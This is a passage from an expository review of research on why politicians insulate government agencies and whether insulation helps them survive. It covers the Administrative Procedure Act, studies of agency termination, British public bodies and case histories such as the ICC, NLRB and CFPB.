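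This is good evidence that members saw procedure as a way to fight over economic policy. The bill's exemptions also support this reading, because they spared most agencies older than the New Deal. But the votes provide little evidence about the insurance theory, because they came six years before the APA and the analysis doesn't measure whether members expected to lose power. The civil rights score is also a poor measure of how much a member cared about fair procedure, since it largely reflected regional conflict.

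Other explanations also fit the timing. When Roosevelt vetoed Walter–Logan, he objected that Congress had not waited for a committee his attorney general had appointed to study agency procedure. The United States entered the war within a year, and no member introduced a procedure bill in 1942 or 1943. The Democrats may have taken up the subject simply because the study and the war were over. The courts also became friendlier while the party's prospects worsened, so one case cannot show which change mattered more.

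Rabkin (2023) objects that calling the Act a compromise between friends and enemies of the New Deal reduces the legal debates of the 1930s to a party quarrel and leaves out other problems that the attorney general's committee thought deserved reform. According to a review on the blog Notice & Comment, Edward Stiglitz argues in *The Reasoning State* that the enacting coalition's wish to control agencies cannot alone explain the Act, since the coalition included essentially all of Congress.

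The Republicans' votes are harder to explain than the Democrats'. Schwartz (1999), in *Comment on “The Political Origins of the Administrative Procedure Act,” by McNollgast*, argued that the Republicans should have waited. They had a good chance of winning Congress in 1946 and the presidency in 1948, and loose procedures would then have served them well. If they lost the presidential election, the Democrats would probably still want the Act, and the Republicans could agree to it then.

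McNollgast answered that the Republicans could not count on winning the presidency, and that the Act gave them some protection at once. If they did win full control, they could still repeal New Deal laws. The 1948 election supports this answer, because Truman won and the Democrats retook both chambers. If the Republicans had waited until then, they would have had little to bargain with, although they could have raised the matter while they controlled Congress in 1947 and 1948.

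Schwartz also asked why Congress passed a general law when it could have protected the most exposed agencies one by one. He suggested that lawyers wanted a general law because it created work for them in every agency. The American Bar Association had drafted the first broad reform bill in 1933, and many people called the final version "the ABA bill". The lawyers' interest explains the Act's breadth better than the insurance theory does. But it doesn't explain why the Act passed in 1946 rather than 1940, since the lawyers had wanted reform all along and the Democrats had changed their minds.

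The content of the Act raises one more doubt, since one might expect Democrats worried about Republican agency heads to have asked for stricter limits on rule-making. The legal scholar Martin Shapiro, whom McNollgast cite, describes the Act's rules on individual cases as mostly a conservative victory and its rules on rule-making as an almost total liberal one. Agencies could write new rules without trial-like hearings, and courts could overturn a rule only if it was arbitrary or irrational. Still, agencies in the 1940s made much of their policy by deciding individual cases, so the Act's stricter rules on those cases covered much of what a hostile agency head could do.

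### Procedure acts and vetoes in the states

The American states offer many more cases, because they adopted their own general procedure acts in different years and under different governments. In *The Political Economy of State-Level Administrative Procedure Acts* (2004), de Figueiredo and Vanden Bergh tested five hypotheses about when a state would adopt such an act. Adoption was more likely when a Democratic supermajority in the legislature faced a Republican governor, and when Democratic control looked temporary.

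Only the second condition involves insurance, because a supermajority that constrains a governor of the other party faces an opponent who already holds office.

The pattern also depended on which party held the legislature, which de Figueiredo and Vanden Bergh call a "distinctive partisan bias". A general theory of insurance does not explain this difference. Perhaps Democrats had more regulation to protect, but Republicans who expected defeat should also have found procedures useful, because procedures slow new regulation.

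Acs and Ruder (2011), in *Administrative Procedure Acts as a Mechanism of Political Control*, doubt that a wish to lock in policy explains administrative procedure acts at all. A legislature might protect one programme with special procedures, but a general act binds nearly every agency, including those whose policies the majority would like to change. In their account, governors who are weak managers accept such an act because it helps them oversee their officials. Legislatures want one under divided government to prevent drift, and under unified government to help an allied governor run the bureaucracy. Their test, also on the states, supported this account.

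So two theories fit the record of state adoptions. Many states also copied their acts from model statutes, which makes it risky to treat each adoption as a separate decision. A legislature may have acted when it did because a ready-made text had just become available. Rossi (2007) reviewed this research in *Politics, Institutions and Administrative Procedure* and judged it inconclusive about when states adopt or amend these acts. He wanted much fuller data, including evidence on how long the procedures last and whether model statutes limit party influence.

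De Figueiredo's 2003 study compared the conditions under which states adopted the item veto, which lets a governor strike single items from a spending bill. He found that fiscal conservatives were more likely to support it when they expected to lose the legislature, since a governor could then restrain their successors' spending. This is closer to a direct test of insurance, but it concerns budgets rather than agencies. The veto also protects them only if later governors are thriftier than later legislatures. In many states, voters had to approve the change, so legislators' fears cannot be the whole explanation.

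### Federal agencies over a century

Dan Wood and John Bohte (2004) studied the original design of 141 federal agencies that Congress created between 1879 and 1988. They found that features that would make an agency hard for later politicians to control were more common in agencies created when turnover in Congress was high and in those created when Congress and the president were in conflict.

The turnover result supports the insurance theory, and it covers a long period with very different party systems. But turnover is a rough measure of the fear of losing control. Many members can retire without their party losing its majority, and in a closely divided chamber the majority can change when only a few seats do. The conflict result is ambiguous in the same way as the finding about Republican governors, because Congress may have been restraining the president of the day.

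In *Presidents and the Politics of Agency Design* (2003), Lewis examined agencies created between 1946 and 1997 for features such as boards, fixed terms and placement outside the president's immediate control. He found that divided government made insulation more likely when the majority in Congress was large. This makes sense because a president can veto a bill creating an agency he dislikes. A small majority has to give him some of what he wants, whereas a majority close to two-thirds can threaten to override him.

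Patrick Corrigan and Richard Revesz later disputed the effect of divided government. In reply, Lewis (2018), in *Disentangling Whether Divided Government Increases the Probability of Insulation in Agency Design*, criticised their data, re-estimated his own models and again found that divided government increases insulation if the majority is large enough. The dispute suggests that the result is sensitive to how researchers code agencies. The data also contain fewer independent tests than agencies, because party control is normally settled for two years at a time and agencies from the same Congress therefore usually share it. Only 27 Congresses sat during the period.

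These federal studies all classify agencies by the law that created them. Congress often amends those laws, so an agency classified as uninsulated may have gained insulation later, perhaps just before an election its supporters expected to lose.

Some federal cases do not clearly support either side. McNollgast's theory implies that a united government should give its agencies wide discretion, but they note that New Deal Democrats, who controlled both Congress and the presidency, filled the broadcasting sections of the Communications Act of 1934 with procedural detail. They suggest that the Democrats distrusted the agency's officials, who came from a commission that Republicans had created. De Figueiredo used the same agency as an example of a strong coalition giving officials discretion. The two accounts emphasise different parts of the same statute, which shows how much these tests depend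 on what a researcher counts as insulation.

Berry and Gersen, in *Agency Design and Political Control*, compared how agencies distribute federal money and found that the share of senior posts held by political appointees affects how responsive an agency is to politics. A coalition that limits such posts can therefore expect to change the agency's behaviour, at least in how it distributes money.

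### Appointees about to leave office

A newer test concerns delegation within agencies. The political appointees who run them can formally delegate some of their powers to civil servants, whom a later administration cannot easily dismiss. In 2016, for example, the career official in charge of Alaska's Tongass National Forest used a delegated power to protect old-growth trees from logging.

Feinstein and Nou, in *Strategic Subdelegation*, collected all of the nearly 1,600 transfers of power from appointees to civil servants that agencies published in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, from 1979 to 2019. They used campaign donations to estimate the political distance between the two groups in each agency. Appointees passed on more power when civil servants' views were closer to their own. They were especially likely to do so in an administration's last months before the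 other party took over.

This setting avoids a problem common to the studies of statutes, which is that statutes reflect the concessions to opponents that Moe describes. An agency head can transfer a power without opponents' votes, and usually without public comment or White House review, so the result shows what the people in charge wanted. It also involves the next administration rather than the present one, so conflict with the sitting president is not an obvious explanation.

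The timing result depends on few transitions, however. The presidency passed to the other party five times in those years and to a new president of the same party only once, in 1989, so it is hard to separate the effect of fearing opponents from the ordinary rush to finish paperwork. Civil servants who give to campaigns may be more partisan than their colleagues, which would bias the donation measure.

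Appointees also have motives unrelated to insurance. Feinstein and Nou report more transfers per year under Trump than in any year under Obama, even though Trump's team was openly hostile to the civil service. Their data end in 2019, before the last year of his first term, so a rush at the end cannot explain the higher number.

### Insurance in the study of courts

Scholars of courts have tested the same idea in more countries, with mixed results. In 1994 Mark Ramseyer argued that Japan's Liberal Democrats kept control over judges' careers because they expected to go on winning, while American parties left judges alone because they expected to alternate in power. Tom Ginsburg extended the argument to constitutional courts in his 2003 book on new Asian democracies. He argued that South Korea's evenly matched parties created a strong court because each feared losing, while Taiwan's dominant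 party needed one less. Mexico's ruling party also strengthened its Supreme Court in 1994, six years before it lost the presidency after about seven decades in power. But Maria Popova found that judges in Ukraine faced more political pressure than judges in Russia, although Ukraine's elections were more competitive. A government that fears ruin or prison after a defeat may prefer a compliant court that helps it win. Electoral risk seems to favour independence only when losing office is bearable and the winners are likely to obey the court.

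### Other reasons for independence

A government may create an independent regulator to reassure investors who fear that politicians will later force prices down. Horn stressed this motive, which applies even to a government that is certain of re-election. Comparing sectors within one country helps to separate this motive from political insurance, because the government faces the same electoral odds in every sector. Fabrizio Gilardi compared regulators in 17 European countries and seven sectors, and found that utility regulators generally had more formal independence than regulators in fields such as food safety. Electoral risk alone cannot explain that difference, though a government might also give more insulation to the policies it values most.

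Formal independence can reassure investors only if something stops politicians from taking it away. Pond observes in *Biased politicians and independent agencies* that reforming an independent agency is seldom difficult and often takes only an ordinary law. She argues that politicians hold back because reform carries an informational cost. If so, a government trying to reassure investors might gain as much from a reputation for leaving regulators alone as from a clause protecting their independence.

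Expertise is another possible motive, and beliefs about it can differ from party interest. *From classical to progressive liberalism* points out that classical liberals, who favoured laissez-faire, and progressive liberals, who favoured regulation, both supported expert agencies with wide discretion. If expertise is the motive, agencies with harder tasks should be more insulated, and insulation should change little as an election approaches. As Moe argued, expertise cannot explain a rigid mandate. It also doesn't explain a limit on how many members can come from one party.

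Insulation can also appeal to people who want policy to follow the majority. In *Optimal Control of the Bureaucracy*, Stephenson (2008) argues that moderate insulation can bring agency decisions closer to what most voters want by reducing swings in policy. Suppose voters want a policy at 50, while presidents alternate between 30 and 70. If civil servants who favor a policy near 50 have as much influence as the president, policy alternates between about 40 and 60. A coalition might insulate agencies for this reason, but it would have no reason to hurry to do so before a defeat.

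Politicians may also insulate a decision to avoid blame for it. In 1990 Congress set up a commission to recommend which military bases to close, with rounds in 1991, 1993 and 1995. Members who disliked the result could reject only the whole list, so each could tell local voters that he or she had no control over the choice. The arrangement was temporary and covered an unpopular decision that both parties wanted somebody else to make. Insurance should instead produce lasting protection for a policy that its sponsors are proud of and expect their opponents to attack.

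Conflict with the sitting president is the hardest motive to separate from insurance, because it leads to the same kind of statute. Postell (2023) summarises the research as finding that Congress gives broad powers to politically accountable officials under united government, but narrow powers to insulated officials under divided government. Distrust of the current president could explain this pattern without any concern about the next one. The most useful cases are therefore those in which one party holds every branch but expects to lose. These include the APA, passed in 1946 when Democrats controlled Congress and the presidency, and the Pendleton Act, which a Republican president signed.

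Seifter (2019) found that state legislatures often revisit agencies' independence, frequently after partisan realignments. In December 2016, after the Democrat Roy Cooper had defeated North Carolina's Republican governor but before he took office, the Republican legislature cut the number of state employees the governor could hire and dismiss freely from 1,500 to 425. Republicans had raised the limit to 1,500 under their own governor. The expected loss of the governorship explains both the timing and the reversal. But Republicans kept their majority in the legislature, so they were also preparing for a conflict with the new governor that they knew was weeks away.

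## Evidence on whether insulated agencies last longer

A coalition gains little from insulating an agency if its opponents can quickly close it. For decades few scholars checked whether insulation lasts, because most believed that agencies almost never closed. Herbert Kaufman seemed to confirm this in 1976, when he found that only 27 of the 421 federal agencies he examined had closed. But he understated how often agencies close, because he included only those open in 1923 or 1973 and so missed every agency that opened and closed between those years.

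Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, avoided this mistake by listing the American agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and recording which had closed. Of the 426 agencies, 251 had closed by the end of 1997. That is 59%, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*, although Lewis's article gives 62%. Lewis's 2004 article tested whether insulation helps agencies last, using a slightly revised list of 423 agencies, of which 250 (also 59%) had closed. The median life of the 423 agencies was ten years, counting those still open in 1997 only up to that year.

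### A model of agency lifetimes

Agency lifetimes are hard to compare directly because some agencies were still open when the data ended. If an agency opened in 1990 and still existed in 1997, we know only that it lasted at least seven years. A survival model uses this partial information together with the complete lifetimes of agencies that closed.

Lewis's main model assumes that the logarithm of an agency's lifetime follows a bell curve. The centre of the curve, *u*, depends on the agency's features. The chance that an agency lasts at least *t* years is then

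S(*t*) = 1 − Φ[(ln *t* − *u*)/1.39],

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given value, and 1.39 is Lewis's estimate of the spread.

When every feature in the model is set to zero, *u* is 2.26. This describes a permanent agency with a single head, created by executive action, with no regulatory task and none of the insulating features. Its median life is e^2.26, or 9.6 years. For a life of 15 years, (ln 15 − 2.26) / 1.39 is 0.32. About 63% of a standard normal distribution lies below that value, so the agency has a 37% chance of lasting 15 years.

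Creating the same agency by statute raises *u* by 0.49, to 2.75. Its median life becomes 15.6 years, and its chance of lasting at least 15 years rises to 51%.

The other estimates work the same way. The last column of the table converts each one into its effect on the median life, holding everything else constant.

| Feature | Change in *u* | Standard error | Median life multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
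| Created by statute | +0.49 | 0.18 | 1.6 |
| Excluded from presidential reorganisation | +2.45 | 0.77 | 11.6 |
| Exempt from normal White House budget review | +1.41 | 0.52 | 4.1 |
| Fixed terms | +0.43 | 0.33 | 1.5 |
| Party balance | +1.16 | 0.55 | 3.2 |
| Run by a board or commission | −0.69 | 0.22 | 0.5 |
| Regulatory task | +0.94 | 0.31 | 2.6 |

The second row concerns presidents' power to merge or abolish agencies. For most of the period from 1945 to 1984, they could do so by sending Congress a plan, which took effect unless Congress stopped it. Congress protected some agencies, including cabinet departments, by exempting them.

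The negative estimate for commissions is surprising, given their reputation for independence. Lewis suggests that commissions are easy targets because official reports have often criticised them as slow and inefficient. By his estimates, a commission created by statute with no other protection has a median life of 7.8 years, half that of a similar agency with a single head. Fixed terms raise the median to 12 years, and adding party balance raises it to 38. The commission form therefore seems to help an agency last only when it comes with rules about who serves and for how long.

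These multipliers become unreliable when several are combined. If the commission also regulates an industry and is exempt from budget review, the formula gives a median life of about 400 years, but the data cover only 52 years. Lewis himself makes more cautious comparisons. Holding other features at their average values, he estimates that an agency exempt from budget review has close to a 60% chance of lasting fifty years, compared with 20% for other agencies. The difference is smaller for fixed terms, with a 35% chance for agencies that have them and 25% for those that don't.

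### Why insulation might prolong an agency's life

Veto points make laws hard to repeal, which could explain why agencies created by statute last longer. Lewis accepts this but thinks it is only half of the explanation, because those obstacles matter only if Congress wants to close an agency. He argues that insulated agencies also stay closer to what Congress wants, which gives it less reason to close them.

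Suppose the median member of Congress wants policy at 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. Closing an agency takes time and makes enemies, so Congress tolerates any agency whose policy lies between 30 and 70. A president who wants 20 may push an ordinary agency to 25, outside that range. An agency whose leaders he cannot easily replace might stay near 50.

An insulated agency may remain acceptable to Congress even if Congress cannot control it either, because the agency will then stay close to what the Congress that created it wanted. Lewis shows that the views of the median member of Congress change much more slowly than the president's, which can move from one end of the scale to the other in a single election. If the median moves from 50 to 55 over twenty years, an agency still at 50 is in little danger.

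Presidents could avoid provoking Congress by keeping ordinary agencies within the acceptable range. Lewis expects them to try, but he thinks they sometimes misjudge Congress or take advantage of its inattention.

One problem with this argument is that a president who is getting the policy he wants from an agency has good reason to veto a bill that would close it. Lewis himself finds that closures are more common when one party controls both branches, and he concludes that an agency protected by either branch is unlikely to close. His explanation works better over two presidencies. The first president moves the agency far from what Congress wants, so Congress no longer defends the agency when the next president, who dislikes it, takes office.

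Lewis tests his explanation using fixed terms and party balance. Neither makes an agency legally harder to abolish, so if they prolong its life, the difficulty of passing laws cannot be the reason. But the estimate for fixed terms is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from cutting the median life by a fifth to nearly tripling it. The test therefore depends mainly on party balance, which only 23 of the agencies had. Lewis also had no measure of the policies that agencies produced, so he had to assume that insulated agencies were closer to Congress.

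Lewis checked one rival explanation, that presidents who want a smaller government might close the agencies that are easiest to close, usually those created without a statute. If so, statutory protection should matter more under Republican presidents, but he found no sign that it did.

### How far to trust the estimates

Coalitions don't choose which agencies to insulate at random. They may insulate the agencies with the most determined opponents, which would make insulation look less effective than it is. Or they may insulate the agencies with the most committed supporters, in which case those supporters, rather than the design, may be keeping the agencies open. Lewis says that an ideal analysis would measure each agency's support from its clientele. He had no such measure, so he controlled for the type of work the agency did. He also controlled for whether government was divided when the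 agency was created, and in other versions for the size of the majority and recent turnover in Congress. His conclusions held, but none of these controls separates the effect of an agency's design from the effect of its supporters.

The largest estimate in the table, for exclusion from reorganisation, is also among the least reliable. Lewis warns that it may exaggerate the effect, because only one excluded agency closed in the whole period. That agency was the Department of Health, Education and Welfare, which Congress split in 1979 by creating a separate Department of Education. Many of the other excluded agencies were cabinet departments, whose size and importance may have protected them even without the exclusion.

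Lewis's estimate may overstate how much exemption from budget review helps agencies survive, because agencies that last longer have more time to gain an exemption. Lewis knew which agencies were exempt but not when each became exempt, and some gained the exemption after they opened.

Lewis also used one-tailed tests, which count only evidence in the predicted direction and so make it easier for a result to reach significance. This matters little for most of the devices, because the effects of all except fixed terms are also significant at the 5% level in a two-tailed test. The effect of fixed terms is significant only in the one-tailed test, at the 10% level.

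The definition of termination affects what every estimate measures. Lewis relied on the United States Government Manual but didn't count an agency as terminated if the government had only renamed it or moved it whole into another body. An independent agency could therefore become an office inside a department, lose its independence, and still count as a survivor. A commission whose members lost their removal protection in 2026 would also count as a survivor. Conversely, Lewis counted four narcotics agencies as terminated when the government replaced them with the Drug Enforcement Administration, even though the change benefited people who wanted stricter drug enforcement.

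The results also don't cover advisory commissions, international agencies, or educational and research institutions, which Lewis left out. A body that mainly studies a problem or advises a minister might serve different people and face different opponents than an agency that issues permits or fines.

### When the founders' opponents take office

An important test of the insurance theory is whether insulated agencies survive when their opponents win power. In his 2002 article, Lewis argued that politicians who fail to stop an agency's creation will try to destroy it once they get the chance. The Eisenhower administration closed the Bureau of Agricultural Economics, which had angered southern conservatives with a community survey in Mississippi and members of Congress with unwelcome forecasts of cotton prices. In 1995 the new Republican majority in Congress eliminated the Bureau of Mines and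 most of its work. It also ended the National Biological Service as a separate agency but moved most of its staff to the Geological Survey, which survived although Republicans had targeted it too.

Lewis's 2004 article estimates the effect with a Cox model, which measures how each factor changes the risk that an agency closes in a given year. Having a president from a different party than the president who was in office when the agency was created raises the yearly risk by 65%. A change of party in the House has no clear effect. Creation by statute lowers the risk by about 46%, so an agency created by statute faces roughly the same risk under a president from the other party as an agency created by executive action faces under a president from the same party.

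Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, used a similar list of agencies but left out temporary ones. Their estimates imply that an agency created while one party controlled the presidency and the House faces about three and a half times the yearly risk of termination once the other party controls both.

These results are stronger evidence that the founders' fears were justified than that insulation works. Lewis's Cox model assumes that each insulating device cuts the risk of termination by the same proportion whoever governs. It therefore cannot show whether insulation works as well against a determined opponent as it does in quieter times. A coalition seeking insurance would care most about the determined opponent. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, was part of Congress, so the White House did not control its budget. That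 did not protect it from a new congressional majority, which abolished it in 1995.

### The dangerous first years

Scholars have disagreed about how an agency's risk of closing changes with age. The economist Anthony Downs thought new agencies were the most vulnerable because they had not yet built ties with their clientele. Theories of deliberate insulation suggest instead that an agency should be safest while the coalition that designed it holds power and become more vulnerable as that coalition breaks up.

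Carpenter and Lewis proposed a third pattern, in which an agency's risk of being abolished starts low, rises and then falls. In their model, politicians don't know whether a new agency will be competent and loyal, and they learn mainly from rare events such as a scandal or a safety disaster. Closing an agency is expensive and almost impossible to reverse, so they wait for more evidence before acting. The risk rises as bad news accumulates, then falls because the agencies that remain are mostly those with good records. Congress abolished the Federal Home Loan Bank Board in 1989, after its failures in the savings and loan crisis had become obvious, which fits this account.

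The data on 398 agencies roughly show the risk to an agency rising and then falling, but they do not establish when it peaks. The paper's abstract puts the peak at five years after an agency's creation, while its conclusion gives a best estimate of twelve. In the paper's least restrictive model, the highest early estimates are for years two and five, which are too close to tell apart. The first year is probably safer than the fifth, and several later years are safer too.

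This pattern makes early insulation more valuable, because a device that holds for only fifteen years would still cover the period when an agency is most likely to close. Ragusa and Birkhead found a similar pattern in the repeal of major laws.

The shape does not prove that politicians are learning, however. Carpenter and Lewis acknowledge that the risk could instead rise as the founding coalition breaks up and then fall as the agency finds new supporters. They still found the peak after controlling for changes of party, which weakens the first half of that explanation, but they could not test the second half because they had no measure of support from interest groups.

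Carpenter and Lewis also found that agencies were less likely to be closed when the government ran a large deficit. Closing an agency has immediate costs, such as severance pay and moving programmes elsewhere, even though politicians often claim to do it to save money. This finding is less certain than the effect of age because it weakened when they accounted for the number of new agencies created each year.

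### Programmes inside the agency

An agency can close while its work continues. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission, it gave the remaining duties to a new Surface Transportation Board. An agency can also stay open but lose the programmes its founders cared about.

Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell therefore tracked programmes instead of agencies. Their 2010 study of federal domestic programmes created between 1971 and 2003 found that changes in the party make-up of Congress strongly affected how long programmes lasted and how much money they received. Tracking programmes is the more relevant test for a coalition that values the programme more than the organisation. The findings suggest that new majorities can do much of their damage by cutting budgets, without closing anything.

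### British agencies, where one majority can close them

Because Britain has few veto points, the American results would suggest that a change of party is even more dangerous for agencies there.

In *Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism*, Greasley and Hanretty (2016) followed 723 British public bodies, all at arm's length from ministers, between 1985 and 2008. They classified each body by the publicly stated reason for creating it. Some, such as the energy regulator Ofgem, were meant to reassure investors and others that the rules would not change on a minister's whim. Some were meant to keep party bias out of decisions, as the Arts Council did with grants. Others were meant to supply expert advice or, like consumer councils, to represent people affected by a policy.

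Greasley and Hanretty found that bodies set up to make regulation credible were less likely than others to close in any given year. A change of governing party made no difference to the risk. They attribute the first result to the damage that closing such a body does to a government's reputation. A minister who abolishes an energy regulator may get the policy he wants, but companies deciding whether to build a power station may then trust the government less.

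This explanation resembles Horn's, in which politicians insulate an agency because they benefit from other people's confidence. It also helps explain why formal protection can last even when a parliamentary majority could easily repeal it. But it gives less reason to expect a safety regulator to survive if the companies it regulates would welcome its closure, since they would be unlikely to punish the government for closing it.

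The finding about party change rests on little evidence, because power changed parties only once in those years, when Labour replaced the Conservatives in 1997. That change was also fairly mild, since Labour had promised to keep to Conservative spending plans for two years. The study ends before the next change, in 2010, when a new coalition government took office and soon announced plans to abolish nearly 200 public bodies.

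Right-wing governments closed more bodies than left-wing ones. High public debt also raised the risk of closure, particularly under left-wing governments. This is roughly the opposite of what Carpenter and Lewis found for American deficits, so these findings don't support a general rule about whether tight budgets protect or endanger agencies.

Oliver James and colleagues (2016) studied British executive agencies, which deliver services under ministers' direction. They found that between 1989 and 2012 ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially when an agency received a lot of media attention. The two British studies can both be right, partly because ministers can change without a change of party. Greasley and Hanretty also left out executive agencies because they are not meant to be independent.

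Agencies that missed their targets were no more likely to close, and their replacements did no better, which fits poorly with the idea that politicians close agencies after learning that they work badly. Agencies that relied less on money voted by Parliament were somewhat less likely to close. This matches the American estimate for exemption from White House budget review, although the two arrangements are different.

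### Policies that people stop fighting over

All these studies compare agencies that may have differed from the start. Referendums reduce this problem because a proposal that wins 50.5% of the vote is probably much like one that wins 49.5%, except that the first becomes law. Any large difference decades later between proposals that narrowly passed and those that narrowly failed therefore probably comes from the result of the vote.

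The economist Zach Freitas-Groff used this method on more than 800 policies put to close referendums in American states since 1900. According to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023), passing a referendum raised a policy's chance of being in force 20, 40 or 100 years later by more than 40 percentage points. After a century, a little under 80% of the policies that narrowly passed were in force, compared with a little under 40% of those that narrowly failed. Most of the failed proposals that eventually succeeded did so in the first few decades.

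Freitas-Groff attributes this persistence to fading attention. A referendum takes place when interest in an issue is unusually high. People then turn to other matters, and neither side returns to the issue, even if voters would now choose differently. He found less persistence where a policy was likely to attract more interest after the vote. He did not find that having a policy in place changed people's minds or led to more support for it over time.

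This counts against the broadest version of feedback theory, in which a policy lasts because people come to support it. It is weaker evidence against Patashnik, whose account depends on firms and organised groups, because a company can have a strong interest in keeping a rule that has never become more popular.

The pattern also depends on advocates giving up after a defeat. *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* (Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz, 2023) compared municipalities that narrowly passed or rejected local proposals to conserve land. A municipality that narrowly rejected a proposal went on to hold about 0.5 more referendums, and pass about 0.28 more, than one that narrowly approved a proposal. Early defeats were often reversed, presumably because conservation groups were organised and ready to try again.

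Agencies may benefit less from fading attention than the policies in these referendums do. A ban or a change in voting rules can stay in force without renewal, but most agencies need new money every year and new leaders every few years, and each decision gives opponents another chance to challenge the agency. Fixed terms and independent funding make these decisions less frequent, so they may protect an agency partly by keeping it off the agenda. They offer less protection to an agency whose work regularly makes the news.

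## How insulated agencies are undone

Opponents of an insulated agency can repeal the law that created it, but they often have easier options. They can fill its top posts with their own people, leave its powers unused, or persuade judges to strike down the rule that protects its leaders. They can also cut its staff and budget, which weakens it without changing its legal powers. A safeguard against one of these tactics may not prevent the others.

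### Repeal: the Interstate Commerce Commission

Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) in 1887, largely because farmers and small shippers complained about railway charges. A president could remove its five commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Congress later gave the ICC control of trucking too. By the mid-twentieth century, the trucking firms it regulated were among its strongest defenders because it kept new competitors out.

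Two 1980 laws ended most of the Interstate Commerce Commission's control over rail and trucking prices and over who could start a trucking business. By 1995 the commission had little left to do. A Republican Congress funded it only through the end of that year, and President Clinton, a Democrat, signed the law that abolished it.

The Interstate Commerce Commission lasted 108 years, which supports Moe's claim that American agencies are hard to repeal. Patashnik's account seems to explain its end better than the idea that its founders' opponents took revenge, since both parties agreed to abolish it. The 1980 laws let in competitors and broke up the commission's clientele, much as deregulation did for the Civil Aeronautics Board. Horn would add that legislators gain nothing from preserving an agency once the firms it regulates stop benefiting from it. Protection from removal didn't help the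 commissioners because Congress abolished their jobs.

### Appointments: the National Labor Relations Board

The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) decides disputes between American employers and unions. Its five members serve staggered five-year terms, and by law a president may dismiss them only for neglect of duty or malfeasance. The political scientists James Snyder and Barry Weingast showed in 2000 how politicians can still steer the board. In their account, the president and the Senate bargain over vacancies to influence who becomes the board's median member, whose vote decides close cases.

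Suppose the board's five members want policies at 20, 30, 60, 70 and 80 on a scale where 100 is best for unions. The median is 60. When the member at 70 leaves, a president who wants 20 would like to appoint someone who shares his view. That one appointment would move the median to 30.

The Senate can limit the move because it must approve the nominee. If the deciding senator wants policy at 50, that senator would rather leave the seat empty and keep policy at 60 than see it fall to 30. The senator will accept nothing below 40, which is as far from 50 as 60 is. The president therefore does best to nominate someone at 40.

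Ronald Reagan took office in 1981, and by 1983 his appointees had a majority on the NLRB. Over the next two years they overturned a series of rulings that had favoured unions. Staggered terms delayed this majority but did not prevent it. In Moe's theory, the political winners who create an agency expect such losses, so they try to limit the number of political appointees. In de Figueiredo's model, this kind of loss cannot occur, because an insulated programme keeps its value whoever governs.

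A president can quickly disable an agency by dismissing its members. In January 2025, Donald Trump removed Gwynne Wilcox, a Democratic member of the National Labor Relations Board whose term ran until 2028. That left the board with two members, one fewer than it needs to decide cases, so it could issue no decisions for most of the year.

### Refusal: the EPA under Anne Gorsuch

An agency's head can also weaken it by doing less. Reagan's first EPA administrator, Anne Gorsuch, cut staff and repeatedly reorganised the enforcement office, and the number of cases the agency sent for prosecution fell sharply. The Clean Air Act still set deadlines and let citizens sue, but those provisions worked best when the agency missed a legal deadline, and much enforcement is left to the agency's discretion. In 1985 the Supreme Court held, in a case about another agency, that courts should normally not review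 an agency's decision to take no enforcement action.

The Democratic-controlled House of Representatives held Gorsuch in contempt in 1982 for withholding documents. She resigned in March 1983, and her successor rebuilt much of the enforcement programme. The episode fits what McCubbins and colleagues call fire-alarm oversight, which worked here partly because the House wanted to respond. Patashnik would point to the environmental groups that kept up the pressure. The episode also suggests that a refusal to enforce a law can be easier to reverse than its repeal, since Gorsuch's successor needed no new law to resume enforcement.

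### The design of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

The history of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) includes all these routes except outright repeal. Congress created it in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 to protect people who borrow, save and send money. Its supporters thought the older bank regulators had neglected consumers before the financial crisis. They expected banks and later governments to attack the new agency, so they gave it an unusually complete set of protections.

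| Feature | Threat its designers had in mind | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Single director with a five-year term | Deadlock on a commission, or a new leader after every election | A president can now end the term at any time |
| Removal protection | Dismissal over a disagreement on policy | The Supreme Court struck it down in 2020 |
| Money from the Federal Reserve, up to a cap | Budget cuts by Congress | The Supreme Court upheld it in 2024, but Congress nearly halved the cap in 2025 |
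| A place inside the Federal Reserve, which cannot overrule it | Control by a cabinet department or by bank regulators | Still law, but no defence against the bureau's own head |
| Offices and duties named in the statute | Leaders who close parts of the bureau | A judge relied on them in 2025 to block mass layoffs |
| Enforcement by state officials as well | A bureau that declines to act | States can still sue on their own |

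Opponents won some concessions, as Moe would expect. The Act exempted most car dealers from the bureau's authority and let a council of financial regulators overturn the bureau's rules by a two-thirds vote. In 2011, 44 Republican senators sought the kind of political access that Moe says opponents want, saying they would confirm no director until Congress replaced the post with a board and took control of the bureau's budget.

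The Supreme Court also gave the designers a warning three weeks before President Obama signed the Act, when it struck down an arrangement that gave members of an accounting board two layers of removal protection. It left single layers alone, and the bureau's supporters presumably thought theirs was safe.

### What the removal clause achieved

The clause was first tested in 2017, when Trump took office and the Democratic director, Richard Cordray, stayed on for ten months before resigning. Mick Mulvaney, whom Trump named acting director, requested no money from the Federal Reserve for one quarter and ran the bureau on its reserves. In 2018 the Senate confirmed Kathy Kraninger, a Trump nominee, for a term ending in December 2023, so the clause now protected an appointee of the bureau's opponents.

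In June 2020, in *Seila Law*, the Supreme Court held 5 to 4 that Congress could not give removal protection to the sole head of an agency with such powers. It struck down that protection but left the rest of the bureau intact. Joe Biden was the first president to benefit, obtaining Kraninger's resignation on his first day in office.

The ruling probably hurt the bureau's founders more than it helped them, although it looked like a gain at the time. Without it, Biden would have had to wait until Kraninger's term ended in late 2023, but he could then have appointed a director whose term ran until late 2028, covering almost all of Trump's second presidency. Instead, the Democrats gained nearly three years of control under Biden and lost nearly four under Trump, the kind of period for which they had built the protection.

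In the second ruling, in May 2024, the Court sided with the bureau, holding 7 to 2 that Congress could let an agency draw its money from the Federal Reserve without a yearly vote. The ruling helped the bureau less than it seemed to, because the funding arrangement protects it from Congress but still depends on a director who wants to spend the money.

### The bureau since 2025

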